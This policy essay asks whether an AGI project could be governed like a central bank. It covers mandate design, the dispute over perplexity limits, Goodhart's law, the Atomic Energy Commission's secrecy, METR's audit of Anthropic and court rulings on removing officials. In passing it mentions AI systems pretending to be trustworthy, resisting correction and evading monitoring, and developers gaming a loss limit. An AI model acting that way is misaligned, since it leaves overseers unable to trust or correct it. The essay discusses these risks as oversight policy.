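The Straits Times reported a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. Nine days after the poll ended, six companies signed the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a new campaign, Team Human, that wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

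Values are even harder to write into a mandate, because someone has to write rules for what an AGI should do when people's interests conflict. Forethought points out that even a worldwide democracy would leave out future people, animals and digital minds. A law could specify how much weight an AGI should give them, but the public has no settled preference on which to base it.

Congress can legislate without a consensus, as it did for the Fed in 1935. But if a mandate passes by only a few votes, a small shift in Congress can be enough to repeal it, and if people expect that, the promise isn't credible. The best evidence of agreement is in the same poll, in which 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. This supports a mandate to prevent certain harms more than it supports a mandate to build AGI.

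### Filling in two mandates

The Bank of England's monetary policy remit has five parts: an objective, a measure, a target, a horizon and a duty to explain missed targets.

If Congress tried to write the same five parts for a project to "build AGI safely for the nation", it would have to define every important word in that objective. "The nation" could mean the government, its citizens or American companies, and "safely" depends on how much risk people will accept.

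Congress would then need a way to measure ability. AI researchers have many tests for this, but they quickly become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their MMLU scores, probably because errors in the questions make scores above about 93 percent almost impossible. A mandate that used MMLU in 2020 would have needed a new measure within five years.

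*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a partial solution by combining many tests into a single scale of capability. Researchers can add new tests as old ones become too easy. But the scale measures only what a system can do, and Congress would also need measures of safety and national benefit.

Setting a target is harder still. A target for capability would reward speed. For safety, Congress could adapt an idea that Money and Banking attributes to Tucker, a limit on how often severe financial crises should happen. The limit for AGI might be a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe each year. Economists can estimate the risk of a banking crisis from past crises in many countries, but there have been no AGI catastrophes, so the official estimate would depend heavily on whom Congress asked.

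A deadline would set a time frame for the project but also give it a reason to hurry. Without one, the project could never be late, so the duty to explain a miss would apply to little except a disaster, when an open letter might come too late to help.

A narrower mandate, such as "deploy no model above a stated risk level without stated safeguards", is easier to specify. The law would have to define "deploy" to include use by the project's own staff, since a secret project might never release anything to the public.

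Some AI companies already do something similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

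Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it, an increase of 15 percentage points. Congress could set the limit at 10 points and require the project to add safeguards listed in the law if the model exceeds it, such as filters that outside testers have failed to get around. But with groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points, so the board couldn't be sure whether the model had crossed the limit. It would need larger groups, or a rule that doubtful cases count as over the limit.

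The table compares the results.

| Part of the remit | Bank of England | "Build AGI safely for the nation" | "Deploy no model above a stated risk level without stated safeguards" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Price stability | Disputed | Clear, once the law defines "deploy" |
| Measure | Consumer price index | Capability only | A test for each listed danger |
| Target | 2 percent | No agreed figure | A limit for each listed danger |
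| Horizon | At all times, with a gradual return after a shock | A deadline, which rewards haste | Before every deployment |
| Duty to explain a miss | Open letter if inflation is more than 1 point off | No clear definition of a miss | Report on every breach |

The narrow mandate covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, which is a large gap. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki, who expects new capabilities from the next models and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". Congress could require a search for unlisted dangers, but it couldn't set a limit for each one in advance.

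It also matters who sets the risk limits. Companies that choose their own have goal independence, which Fischer thought even central banks should not have. The White House accord doesn't change this much. According to The Straits Times, its independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, so the designers still choose the standard.

### The perplexity dispute

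A mandate would be much easier to write if a single number could track how dangerous AI was becoming, as the price index tracks inflation. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models.

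A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If it gives them only one tenth, its perplexity is 10, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

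Pachocki argues that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He proposed that developers should agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and should not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader call eight days later for limits with safeguards before each step up.

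OpenAI also published the loss that 13 of its models achieved on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. If a mandate set a limit 0.05 below the current best model's loss, developers would reach it in about four months at the new pace, rather than more than two years at the old one. Legislators therefore couldn't set such a limit and leave it alone for decades.

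Kaplan's reply, published on December 4, praised OpenAI for sharing the data but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, and developers then train models further with reinforcement learning, which gives a model problems to solve and rewards good answers. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

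Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and made large gains in between by other methods. Loss would therefore be a poor target to write into a mandate, just as a price index that barely moved while shop prices rose would be a poor basis for an inflation target.

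Different measures can also show different rates of AI progress. OpenAI's loss figures show a sharp acceleration in 2026, but two composite measures of capability do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the gap.

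Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided both companies used the same passage.

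### When a measure becomes a target

Kaplan's other two drawbacks are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Governments had noticed that the money supply and inflation tended to rise together, so they tried to control inflation by setting targets for money. In Britain in the early 1980s, money grew much faster than the government had planned, but inflation came down anyway. The old relationship no longer held because banks and savers had changed their behavior.

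Inflation targets are less vulnerable because the price index measures something close to what people care about. In addition, a separate statistics office calculates the index, so a central bank can't easily lower the figure without slowing the rise in prices. Perplexity is more like the money supply, since its usefulness as a safety limit depends on its relationship with something else.

That relationship could break in at least two ways. One is that developers raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite and it would pass any limit. Anyone would notice this trick. But a company could also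 change its tokens or training method for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and then even an honest auditor might not know whether to call it cheating.

The other is that developers put their effort into whatever the limit leaves out, so a limit meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments for this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

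An earlier measure of AI progress had similar problems. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, gave extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that newer methods, such as generating artificial training data, can improve models in ways such rules often don't count. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws were relying on pretraining just as companies were moving to other methods. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, so a legislature that had dropped it as a measure would soon have wanted to restore it.

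Perplexity can still be useful. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would be good overall, but worse than other ways to slow AI down. They would have auditors read the training code and data, try to bring out abilities that a company had hidden, and amend the standard as problems appeared. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how companies divide their computing power between uses.

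Using several measures makes cheating harder, but as in central banking, somebody has to decide which measure matters more when one improves and another gets worse. Tucker wanted the law to rank objectives for this reason. Nobody has yet proposed a ranking for these measures, so a board that used them would have a good deal of goal independence.

A limit could also make the commitment problem worse over time. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from fully using. The longer the limit lasted, the further a company or government could jump ahead by breaking it. In Barro and Gordon's model, by contrast, the temptation to create surprise inflation doesn't grow just because the government has kept its promise for a long time. This is a strong argument for giving an independent board the power to enforce the limit,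 because a voluntary promise would become harder to keep as the damage from breaking it grew.

Outsiders raised most of these objections within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its figures. Tucker requires that there be experts outside an agency, partly so they can find its mistakes. In a classified project, the people who chose the measure might have been the only ones able to criticize it.

### Isn't the Fed's mandate vague too?

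A defender of an AGI project could say that Congress should write "safely" into the law and let a board decide what the word means, as Congress let the Fed interpret "stable prices".

An AGI project's mandate need not be perfect, since a central bank's mandate to keep "stable prices" is also vague. But "stable prices" is vague only within narrow limits. Reasonable people might choose zero, 2 or perhaps 3 percent inflation, and all of them would agree that 10 percent was a failure. In contrast, two people who both want AGI built "safely for the nation" might disagree about whether to start the project at all.

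The government had also published consumer price figures for decades before the Fed announced its inflation target in 2012, so the Fed only had to choose a number for a familiar measure. An AGI board would have to choose the measure too, while people still disagree about which measures work. When the Fed changes its mind about inflation, as it did in 2020 and 2025, it can correct a mistake over the next few years, but a board that underestimates an AGI may not be able to correct its mistake.

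The Fed's vagueness is also a poor precedent because supporters of independence such as Tucker want Congress to repair it.

The reply works better for the narrow mandate. Congress could set the general rule and require a board to propose the list of dangers, the limits and the safeguards, which would take effect only if Congress approved them. The five-year reviews that Archer and Levin suggest for central banks would be far too slow, because families of models are released and replaced in that time. Congress would probably have to vote on the list every year, and to vote sensibly, members would need to know what the newest systems could do.

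## Can good results justify a project the public cannot see?

If Congress can't define the aims of an AGI project precisely, a defender might ask the public to judge the project by its results instead. That works only under three conditions:

1. People outside the project can see the outcomes.
2. The project makes similar decisions many times, so outsiders can tell skill from luck.
3. After a failure, somebody still has the power to replace the officials or change the mandate.

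Central banks meet these conditions fairly well when they set interest rates. Anyone can look up the inflation figures, the FOMC has usually voted eight times a year, and Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate if it dislikes the results. The effects of the votes overlap, so they are not eight separate tests, but over a decade they still add up to a record.

### How a record builds up

Suppose a competent board makes a successful decision 90 percent of the time and an incompetent one 60 percent of the time. At the start, the public thinks the board is equally likely to be either kind. After n successes in a row, the chance that it is competent is

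0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ)

| Successes in a row | Chance that the board is competent | Chance that its next decision succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 88% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

One success is weak evidence that a board is competent, because even an incompetent board usually succeeds. But if the board's first decision fails, the chance that it is competent drops to 20 percent, and legislators have a good reason to replace it.

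If a project makes its decisive choice only once, such as whether to start using a system that nobody could later switch off, it has no such record beforehand. The public would have to accept the 25 percent chance of failure in the top row of the table. Even if the choice went well, the chance that the board was competent would be only 60 percent, so the success would be a poor reason to give the same people more power.

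Secrecy can also make a longer record poor evidence of competence. Suppose a project announces its successes and hides its failures. An incompetent board needs about eight attempts on average to produce five successes, and a competent one needs between five and six. The public sees five successes either way, and can't learn much from them without knowing the number of attempts.

Democracies often make one-off decisions, such as whether to fight a war, without a record to judge them by. A defender could raise this as an objection, but people who accept these decisions mostly do so because elected leaders make them and answer for them. A board that claims independence from elected leaders can't use that justification.

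### A secret technology under a civilian commission

The United States has put a secret and dangerous technology under a partly insulated body before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, after a long public argument about whether soldiers or civilians should control the atomic bomb. On January 1, 1947, the AEC took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories from the Army. The AEC's existence and legal powers were public, but the law automatically made almost all information about building atomic weapons secret unless the commission released it.

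The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had several of the safeguards that people now propose for an AGI project. The president nominated its five commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in ...". Nine outside experts with access to the secrets sat on a General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In Congress, nine senators and nine representatives formed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the law required the AEC to keep them "fully and currently informed".

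However, the AEC could make bombs and bomb material only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Although its commissioners had secure posts and it had its own laboratories, this requirement was like having the president set the Fed's interest rate every year.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its nine advisers, eight of whom met at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed the crash program. Most of them considered the bomb a potential weapon of genocide and hoped the United States could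 set an example by not building it. The ninth adviser, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not bring himself to oppose the program.

Three of the five commissioners also advised President Truman against the program. But Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, lobbied hard for it, as did the military and the other two commissioners. On January 31, 1950, Truman met for a few minutes with the secretaries of state and defense and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and announced the same day that the AEC would continue work on it.

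The commissioners' legal protection let three of them tell the president he was wrong without fearing dismissal, and Truman heard the case against the bomb before deciding. But they had no veto, and their independence did little to widen the debate, which took place in secret among a small group of officials, scientists and legislators. The public learned of it in November 1949 mainly because Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, let slip on television that scientists were working on a superbomb.

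Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb is still hard to judge by its results. The design scientists had in mind in 1949 did not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, which suggests that the advisers' hope of setting an example was mistaken. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but that could be because the bomb deterred an attack or because the world has been lucky. Historians with access to the archives still can't settle whether the decision was right after more than 70 years, so voters could hardly have judged it at the next election.

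The outside advisers' positions were less secure than the commissioners'. In 1954 the AEC voted 4 to 1 against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, which it had suspended the previous December. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the majority based its written opinion on his character and his associations with communists. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that they might lose their access if they gave unwelcome advice.

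### What the AEC told the public about fallout

The United States carried out about 100 nuclear tests above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and some of the fallout drifted over towns in Nevada and Utah. The Atomic Energy Commission repeatedly assured residents that they were in no danger. It warned Kodak and other film manufacturers where fallout might go, because radioactive dust fogged their film, but it gave no such warning to farmers whose cows ate contaminated grass.

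In the Bravo test in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September. Ten days after the test, the AEC announced that it had evacuated 236 islanders and 28 Americans, that there were no burns and that all were well. Many of the islanders soon developed burns and lost hair. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside.

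The AEC sometimes used secrecy to protect itself as well as the country. In April 1947 an official instructed staff to classify documents about experiments on people if publication might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The instruction became widely known only in the 1990s. Presidents didn't always push for candor either. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested keeping the public confused about the difference between fission and fusion, according to the diary of Gordon Dean, then the AEC's chairman.

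A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the AEC had suppressed evidence that fallout was harming people and animals. In 1990 Congress apologized to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and offered them compensation. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. Four decades after the tests, the scale of the harm was still uncertain, and the commissioners responsible had long since left.

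Since 1954 the AEC had been responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and by the early 1970s critics argued that it favored promotion. This criticism contributed more directly than fallout did to the AEC's breakup in 1974, when Congress gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency. The Joint Committee lost its powers three years later, partly because many members of Congress thought it had become an advocate for the industry it was supposed to oversee.

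Insulating the Atomic Energy Commission from voters helped keep the bomb program in civilian hands and let experts disagree honestly with the president. But he could still overrule them, and they were still not honest with the public. When the people at risk can't see what a body is doing, protecting it from voters can make concealment easier. Congress did eventually replace the commission, but only 27 years after it began work, and long after most of the fallout from its bomb tests.

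The episode may also have damaged trust in a useful technology. Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, and blame its poor reputation on its association with weapons and people's fear of invisible radiation. They base their warning about building AGI in secret partly on this example. Nuclear power had other problems, including its cost, but the AEC had given people a reason to doubt official assurances about radiation.

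### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, argues that developing AGI in secret would make it more dangerous as well as less democratic. He is thinking mainly of an American company that hides its progress with the White House's help, but his argument applies at least as well to a government project. It has four steps:

1. If AGI is secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for making sure that the system does what its developers intend and for checking whether they have succeeded.
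2. Those people will be inclined to believe that they have succeeded, because otherwise they would have to admit to taking enormous risks. The system might also pretend to be trustworthy.
3. The officials above them will lack the knowledge to find their mistakes. They will hesitate to consult outsiders, since each one might leak the secret.
4. The same few people will decide what the system is for, and so could gain extraordinary power.

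Kokotajlo compares AI developers with rocket engineers. SpaceX can simulate its Starship rocket in detail, using physics tested for centuries, but its early flights still blew up. The engineers then found the fault and tried again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training, so he expects more surprises, and a powerful system might resist correction.

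Kokotajlo thinks project leaders will exaggerate the danger that openness would help rivals, because China will probably discover most of what matters by spying. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Kokotajlo also used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway. So he wants developers to publish what their internal systems can do and why they consider them safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to those systems.

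Most of this seems right for safety arguments, since a rival that learns how a project tests for deception doesn't thereby learn how to build AGI. It's less convincing for detailed measurements of progress, which could show competitors what research methods work and help them raise money. Other American companies probably can't spy as well as the Soviet Union did, so they are less likely to have this information already. A public demonstration of a very capable system might also persuade more governments to join the race.

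Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest against a project that tells outsiders nothing. Defenders can try to answer it by dividing the work into stages, letting in outside auditors, or publishing later.

### Can stages replace a track record?

If a project makes many smaller decisions before the decisive one, its overseers can build a record. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's technical staff to report at regular intervals, whenever a system shows one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time "effective compute" grows by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. In 2025, OpenAI's safety rules set this multiple at 2, Anthropic's at 4 and Google DeepMind's at 6.

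Reporting at a smaller multiple gives more evidence of the board's competence. As effective compute grew a thousandfold, a project that reported at every doubling would stop nine times, and one that reported at every sixfold increase would stop three times. With the earlier numbers, a board with nine successes in a row is 97 percent likely to be competent, but a board with three is only 77 percent likely to be.

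The calculation assumes that the early decisions are as hard as the later ones. If they are easier, and a competent board gets 95 percent of them right while an incompetent one gets 90 percent, five successes raise the chance that the board is competent only from 50 to 57 percent, and ten raise it to 63 percent. Years of safe decisions about weak systems would be weak evidence of how the board would handle a system more intelligent than its members. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes part of this problem, warning that trial and error may not work because losing control of such a system would be irreversible.

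Stages are still worth having because they give people a chance to stop. Secrecy also doesn't have to delay bad news inside the government. In 1959 the United States set up a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, and within a year the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

But the stages have to start early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and a secret project could use all of its models that way.

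### Outside auditors and the METR assessment

Legislators could also let a few trusted outsiders, such as auditors, see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This would improve on the arrangement at the AEC, whose advisers saw the evidence but reported to the commission. The public could not read their advice on the hydrogen bomb until the 1970s.

AI companies began trying this in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR would see the evidence and publish its own conclusions.

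On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested the idea on the question of how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's team studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The data included training figures, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

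METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

Outsiders could not have learned this from released models alone. Mowshowitz notes that those models are consistent with a steady pace and a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. It surprised even some of the experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

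METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The company's public risk report in August said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. The central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

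This seemingly small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company or project that judges its own progress is tempted to place itself just below a limit, and here an outsider with access to the figures could object.

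### The limits of checking by proxy

Readers of METR's assessment have to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, because readers know roughly what is missing. But Mowshowitz regrets that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

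Trust matters more here because METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, the main estimate was the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. A reader would need the hidden evidence to judge whether a dissenter had the better argument.

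Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the public will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies can't easily get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra thought METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident had come fairly close to this standard. The Anthropic assessment could not come that close, because the best evidence was also the most useful to competitors.

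This counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's claim that openness has few drawbacks. If Anthropic is right about the redacted material, the best evidence of how fast AI is improving would also partly reveal how to improve it. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgment either, and a company also has commercial reasons to interpret the danger broadly.

Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies do give it access to models. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the risk report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but an auditor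 who wants to be invited back may still soften its criticism.

Outside assessors can also get less access than promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The AEC's advisers had excellent access, but the government still rejected their advice on the hydrogen bomb.

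Legislators, like the public, have been unable to see METR's full evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the unredacted report. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

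The company's agreement is only weak support for the findings, since a business about to sell shares may have had little reason to dispute that its products were improving quickly. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

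A law could fix some of this for a government project by giving auditors access that the project's managers can't withdraw and entitling a committee to the complete evidence, as the Atomic Energy Act did for the Joint Committee. But classification would make other problems worse. METR's staff can quit and criticize Anthropic in public, while an auditor who revealed a classified finding could go to prison. The government could also revoke an auditor's clearance, as the AEC did with Oppenheimer's. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting project staff who object to a decision stay anonymous by having somebody else argue their case. Outside auditors would need similar protection, perhaps by having a court rather than the project decide whether they lose their clearance.

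### Would it help to publish later?

A project could also promise to publish its records after a delay, as the Fed does with its transcripts, which would give officials a reason to prepare well and not hide mistakes. The AEC had no fixed date for releasing most of what it knew about fallout, and much of it came out only after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Anthropic hasn't given a date for lifting its redactions either, and White called them a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

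A better rule would set a different publication delay for each kind of record. Within months, the project could publish how many decisions its board had made and how many times the board had refused permission. Publishing these numbers would stop the project from advertising its successes and hiding its failures, and a rival would learn very little from them. The project could publish its safety arguments later, once auditors had removed the technical details. Training methods might have to stay secret for years, and the weights for longer.

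Delayed disclosure can improve later decisions but can't undo earlier ones. People in Utah got an apology decades after fallout from nuclear tests had landed on them. Delay is an even bigger problem for AGI, because faster AI progress leaves less time between stages. Suppose a project would normally take two years to go from its first checkpoint to its last. If AI doubled the pace of research, the project would take one year, and a record published 18 months after the first checkpoint would come six months too late to influence it.

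## Could the law insulate an AGI body as it insulates the Fed?

A board that can refuse an AGI project permission is much less useful if the president can dismiss the members who refuse. US law protects the Fed's governors against this, and for most of a century it protected the heads of many other agencies too. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed that protection from agencies that exercise executive power but kept it for the Fed. Congress therefore probably can't insulate an AGI board by copying the Federal Reserve Act. Congress does have some weaker options, and other countries have more freedom to protect such a board.

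### The president against the Fed

President Trump demanded lower interest rates for much of 2025. In July he wrote that the Fed's rate was at least 3 percentage points too high and was costing the government hundreds of billions of dollars a year in interest.

On August 20, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He claimed that in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed, she had described two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loans. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump called for her resignation on social media less than 30 minutes after the letter was published, and announced five days later that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denied the fraud and sued, and a district court ordered that she stay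 in office while the case continued.

In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened to charge him over his Senate testimony about renovating the Fed's buildings. Powell called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates. Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, succeeded him as chair in May, but the Fed has since raised rates instead of making the cuts Trump wanted. The chair has only one vote on the FOMC, but a president who could dismiss governors at will could, with the Senate's consent, replace all seven, who make up a majority of the committee.

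### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told her that her service didn't fit his administration's priorities.

Slaughter, a fired FTC commissioner, had a strong precedent on her side. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully fired another FTC commissioner, William Humphrey. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so it used none of the president's executive power. Six justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

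Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who can't carry out the laws alone. He reasoned that voters can hold the president responsible for what officials do only if the president can dismiss them. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first government departments. Roberts wrote that an agency is using executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The FTC does this by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and taking them to court.

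Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found no evidence that the people who wrote and ratified the Constitution had adopted a general rule of dismissal at will. She also pointed to the dozens of agencies that Congress had protected in the same way. Roberts replied that a practice doesn't become constitutional because Congress repeats it. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions.

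Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. He also doubted that neutral experts had ever run them. Humphrey, for instance, seems to have got his job through his loyalty to the Republican Party and his ties to the lumber industry.

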